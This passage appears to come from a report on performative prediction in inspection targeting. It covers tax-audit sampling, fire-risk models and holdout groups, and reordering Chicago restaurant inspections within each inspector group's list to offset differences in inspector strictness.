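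The table does not settle which method gives the best estimate. Adaptive bin sampling is right on average, but its estimates vary so much that a single one is often further from the truth than the estimate from inspecting only the highest scores. When average error and spread are combined in the usual way, the typical error is about 10% for the rule that picks a tenth of inspections at random, 19% for highest scores only, and 25% or more for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates that are not guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for many public uses. The weighted estimate also gains more from several years of data, because averaging four years of results halves its spread if conditions hold steady, while averaging does not remove bias.

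The optimistic rule audited more people with high incomes than the greedy rule did, without finding more tax. The model's errors were larger at high incomes, so the optimistic rule kept choosing those returns. It could also send inspectors to a city's few unusual high-rises year after year, because repeated visits would not make those buildings easy to predict.

This experiment tests only the problem of missing labels, because audits in the replay could not change how anyone filed the next year, whereas an inspection can change a building. The greedy rule may have done well because the pool was a varied random sample, and Henderson and colleagues warn that a larger population may need more deliberate exploration.

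### Random audits under budget pressure

Random inspections are easy to cut because the cost shows up at once and the benefit does not. The sample sizes in GAO's *Tax Gap* show this happening:

| Tax year | Random audit programme, returns selected |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 (old and new methods side by side) |
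| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS attributed the cut in 2016 to declining resources. Since 2019 it has used machine-learning models to choose the sample. In 2021 it drew 1,500 returns at random, giving every return a chance but favouring those that might reveal new kinds of error. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large correction.

The smaller sample gives less detail about particular groups. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It now includes fewer than 500, which makes the margin of error for that group more than twice as wide. To compensate, the agency is exploring ways to combine its random audits with its ordinary ones. That would introduce selective labels, which the estimate has so far avoided, unless the agency can work out how likely each return was to be chosen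 for an ordinary audit.

Checks on the new method have lagged behind its use. GAO found that by August 2025 the IRS had documented how the models work, but that in May it had paused its process for validating them because of competing priorities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that the agency had postponed its next estimate of unpaid tax, which was due that summer.

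A city department has less money and fewer statisticians than the IRS, so it probably does better with a small lottery it can run every year than with an elaborate one it will abandon. It can draw two hundred visits a year and record each site's probability of selection with little more than a spreadsheet.

### Whether a lottery deters

A small chance of a visit may also make owners more careful. If a department inspects strictly by score, an owner can work out that nobody is coming, but a lottery removes that certainty. The effect depends on the penalty. With a selection probability of 0.026 and a $1,000 fine, the expected cost of a violation is $26 a year, less than most repairs cost. In San Diego, where the department charged no penalties for brush violations, a lottery alone would have deterred almost nobody.

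Inspections could also reduce compliance. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits that find nothing can make taxpayers less compliant later, perhaps because people resent them. Their experiment leaves out the effect of audit policy on evasion, and nobody appears to have measured how an inspection lottery affects landlords.

If a lottery does deter violations, it also affects the buildings it passes over, because an inspector might still come. Records from those buildings therefore show the risk without a visit, not the risk without an inspection programme. The risk without a visit is the more useful figure for deciding where to send inspectors next year.

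### Ranking by what a visit prevents

Weights and lotteries correct for missing labels, but they do not correct a fire model that scores buildings as safe because inspectors have been making them safer. To fix that, analysts have to treat past inspections as a cause of the outcome. They add an input for whether and when an inspector last came, fit the model to visited and unvisited buildings together, and then score every building as if nobody had visited. In the earlier example where the department draws lots, unvisited buildings burn at 6% and visited ones at 3%, so the model can recover the *untreated risk* of 6% instead of estimating 4.6%.

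A model fitted to past records can estimate how inspections affect fire risk only if visited and unvisited buildings are otherwise alike. If inspectors go to buildings that look neglected, and nobody records how a building looks, visited buildings may burn more often than unvisited ones. The model would then make inspections appear to cause fires.

A department without a lottery can borrow the effect of a visit from a trial elsewhere. If inspectors visited a share s of a group of similar buildings, and a visit prevents a share e of fires, then

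untreated risk = observed fire rate ÷ (1 − s × e)

At the stable score, s is 46% and the observed rate is 4.6%. If a visit prevents half of fires, the formula gives 6%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of that effect, which ranges from 9% at workplaces to 57% at homes in Surrey in the trials described earlier. Across that range, the formula gives 4.8% to 6.3%.

Once analysts can estimate a building's risk both with and without a visit, they can rank buildings by the difference. A building whose yearly fire risk would fall from 6% to 3% then ranks above one whose risk would fall from 10% to 9%, because 100 visits to buildings of the first kind prevent three fires a year and 100 visits to the second kind prevent one. An ordinary risk score ranks them in the opposite order.

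*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares the two rankings using five randomised trials: grants to poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. People at higher risk benefited more on average in most of the trials, but benefits varied widely among people with the same risk.

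Ranking by effect did substantially better when the researchers could estimate effects accurately, which they simulated by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. No department can do that. The advantage often remained when they deliberately biased the estimates by deleting the treated people who had done best and the untreated people who had done worst. It also remained when they gave extra weight to helping people at high risk. But with the data most of the trials actually had, the models could not estimate individual effects well enough to gain the advantage.

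That is a serious obstacle for fire departments, because fires are rare and an effect is harder to estimate than a risk. Estimating effects for a few broad groups, such as buildings with and without sprinklers, may be more realistic than estimating them for each building. A department with no information on effects is usually better off using untreated risk than the score that ordinary retraining produces. In federal workplace inspections, ranking by risk did nearly as well as ranking by effect, but that does not hold for every programme. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a 2003 study of a model that predicted how long people would stay on unemployment benefits. The model predicted better than earlier ones, yet its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped each person.

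Many people also think those in the most danger deserve help first, which is a moral reason to rank by risk. A tenant in the 10% building is worse off than one in the 6% building, but a visit that lowers the risk in the 10% building by only one percentage point does little for the tenant there. If inspections barely help the most dangerous buildings, the department needs another remedy for them, such as compulsory sprinklers or a court order.

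### Learning from recorded scores

A department that has used several versions of a model may already have data on what its scores do. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose training a second model that takes the score itself as an input. It predicts the outcome Y from a case's characteristics X and the score Ŷ that the case received:

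E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the outcome that would follow if a case with characteristics x received the score ŷ. Analysts can then insert a proposed model's scores and forecast the resulting fires without putting it into use.

The method addresses a problem that ordinary retraining does not account for. The researchers prove that the error of a model fitted under old scores grows with how strongly scores affect outcomes and how far the new scores are from the old ones. This is why the first retrained score in the 6% example was too low as soon as the department adopted it.

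Recording the scores is necessary but not sufficient. If the old model was a fixed formula, every building with the same characteristics got the same score, and no record shows what would have happened to such a building under a different one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations that supply the missing variation:

- **Randomness.** The department added some chance to the scores, as a lottery does.
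- **An overcomplicated model.** The deployed model was more intricate than the real relationship between characteristics and outcomes, so nearly identical buildings received different scores for no good reason.
- **Scores in steps.** The model gave only a few values, such as Washington's "high" and "low". Risk changes smoothly across the boundary while the score jumps, which allows the same comparison as a regression discontinuity design.

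The first is the safest because the department creates the variation itself and knows it is unrelated to the buildings. The other two require analysts to assume a good deal about how smoothly or simply risk varies.

The method also assumes that a score affects only its own building's outcome and does not change the building's characteristics. An inspection adds citations and a visit date to the building's record, so analysts would have to use the characteristics as they stood when the model produced the score. Because the number of visits is limited, one building's score can also affect whether another is visited, so it is better to record the visit as well as the score. Saving every score with its date and model version takes almost no effort, and nobody can recreate a score later if the inputs have changed.

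Pooling records from several rounds of retraining also helps. Rodemann and colleagues show that it gives a more precise estimate of how many cases respond to predictions than using only the round with the most change.

### Buildings held out from the score

The most direct way to keep estimating untreated risk is to leave some buildings unscored. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an organisation choose a random group, compute no scores for it, and fit the next model to that group alone. The rest still benefit from the current model.

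The main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk, so a score refitted to all the patients would underestimate the risk without aspirin. Doctors treat patients in the held-out group without using the score, but still give them standard care, including aspirin if there are other reasons to recommend it. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace this group, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

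A fire department would do the same by leaving held-out buildings to its ordinary practice. Inspectors would still answer complaints there and make legally required visits. If the imagined city held out 500 random buildings, about 100 of them would have been in the top 2,000. Since the number of visits is fixed, inspectors would instead visit the 100 buildings just below the cut-off. About 25% of those have violations, compared with 35% of the 100 they replace, so inspectors would find about ten fewer violations.

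The ethical objection to a held-out group is that a department would knowingly leave some dangerous buildings off its priority list. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that updating without one does more harm, because it spreads the errors over the whole population instead of confining the harm to a small part of it. They prove that with a well-chosen group the total harm need grow no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. At that rate, a population eight times as large would have four times the total harm. If a method's scores stay slightly wrong, the harm per person does not shrink as the population grows, so the total grows eightfold.

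The proof assumes that untreated risk changes over time. If it did not, a department could simply keep its first model. It also treats the people in the group as interchangeable with everyone else in the balance of costs and benefits, which will not satisfy a family in a held-out building that burns. A department can reduce the objection in several ways:

- It can exempt any building with a known serious hazard, and accept that it will learn nothing about buildings of that kind.
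- It can hold each building out for a year and then return it to the list.
- It can draw the held-out group from the middle band of scores, where it has too few inspectors to visit every building anyway. A lottery there takes nothing away that the department could have given to all of them.

The last option has the strongest justification, but it gives no information about the highest scores.

If a small department holds out 500 buildings with an untreated risk of 6%, about 30 will have a fire in a year, far too few to refit a model with dozens of inputs. They may still be enough to correct the overall level of the scores, which the department would do by keeping the old model's ranking and multiplying all its scores by one number. One year of records would place the untreated risk between about 4% and 8%, and four years would narrow that to between 5% and 7%, enough to rule out a stable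 score of 4.6%. Neighbouring departments could reach that precision sooner by pooling their held-out buildings, if they inspect in similar ways.

Held-out groups are suited to outcomes that can be observed without an inspection. A department that predicts violations has to inspect a held-out building to learn whether it has any, and the building is then no longer untreated. The department would need to draw a new group each year and inspect it at the end of the year, which amounts to random inspections.

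### Reordering within each inspector's list

None of these methods corrects for differences between inspectors, because a lenient inspector produces lenient labels even on random visits. In Chicago, where the model ranked restaurants largely by how strict their inspectors were, Singh and colleagues tested several remedies on the city's past inspections.

Setting the inspector inputs in the city's original model to zero when calculating the scores was not enough, because the strictest group's restaurants still ranked first and the most lenient group's last. The researchers also trained three models with mathematical fairness constraints. The best one brought the most lenient group's average detection time into line with the rest of the city, but substantial differences between regions remained.

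Changing how the department used the scores worked better. The researchers assigned each group of inspectors the restaurants it had actually visited, then used the model only to reorder visits within that group's list. Each group made as many inspections per day as before. Restaurants were compared only with others that had the same inspectors, so a strict group's high scores no longer pushed a lenient group's restaurants down the list. A kitchen that scores 7% can come first among the Brown inspectors' restaurants even if every Purple restaurant scores higher.

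The differences in detection time between the Purple and Brown groups became negligible, and the gap between the North and Northwest sides closed. The schedule found violations more slowly than the city's version, but none of the alternatives the researchers tested was clearly both faster and fairer. The schedule is also easier to carry out, because no inspectors have to rush early on and then wait, although it does not account for inspectors' travel time.

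The method leaves the labels as they are. It assumes that a citation from a given inspector means the same thing from one month to the next, and it cannot show whether a Brown restaurant with no citations is more dangerous than a Purple one with several. To compare restaurants across lists, the department would have to assign inspectors to them at random for some visits, or send two inspectors to the same place. The data did not identify individual inspectors, so Singh and colleagues could reorder visits only within groups. A department that knows who made each visit could reorder each inspector's visits separately.

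### Matching the remedies to the five channels

| Channel | Remedy | What the remedy leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Only visited places yield labels | Random inspections with recorded selection probabilities, and inverse weights | Buildings with no chance of a visit, or where nobody lets the inspector in |
| The visit fixes hazards | Past visits as a cause in the model; held-out buildings; ranking by effect | Wide margins of error where fires are rare |
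| Owners change their behaviour | Some chance of a visit for every building; records that follow the address, not the licence | Owners who weigh the odds and decide to take the risk |
| Inspectors judge differently | Reordering within each inspector's list; hiding scores from inspectors | Strict and lenient standards that remain in the labels |
| Inspection history becomes an input | Violations per visit instead of a count of violations; the same assumed date of last visit for every building | Genuine information in old citations, which analysts may lose along with the distortion |

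Some remedies interfere with each other. A random inspection supplies a label and may also prompt a repair, so a building cannot be in both the random sample and the held-out group in the same year. A department that predicts both violations and fires would have to draw the two groups separately. But reordering within lists combines easily with a lottery, because the department can run a separate draw for each inspector and record the probabilities in the same way.
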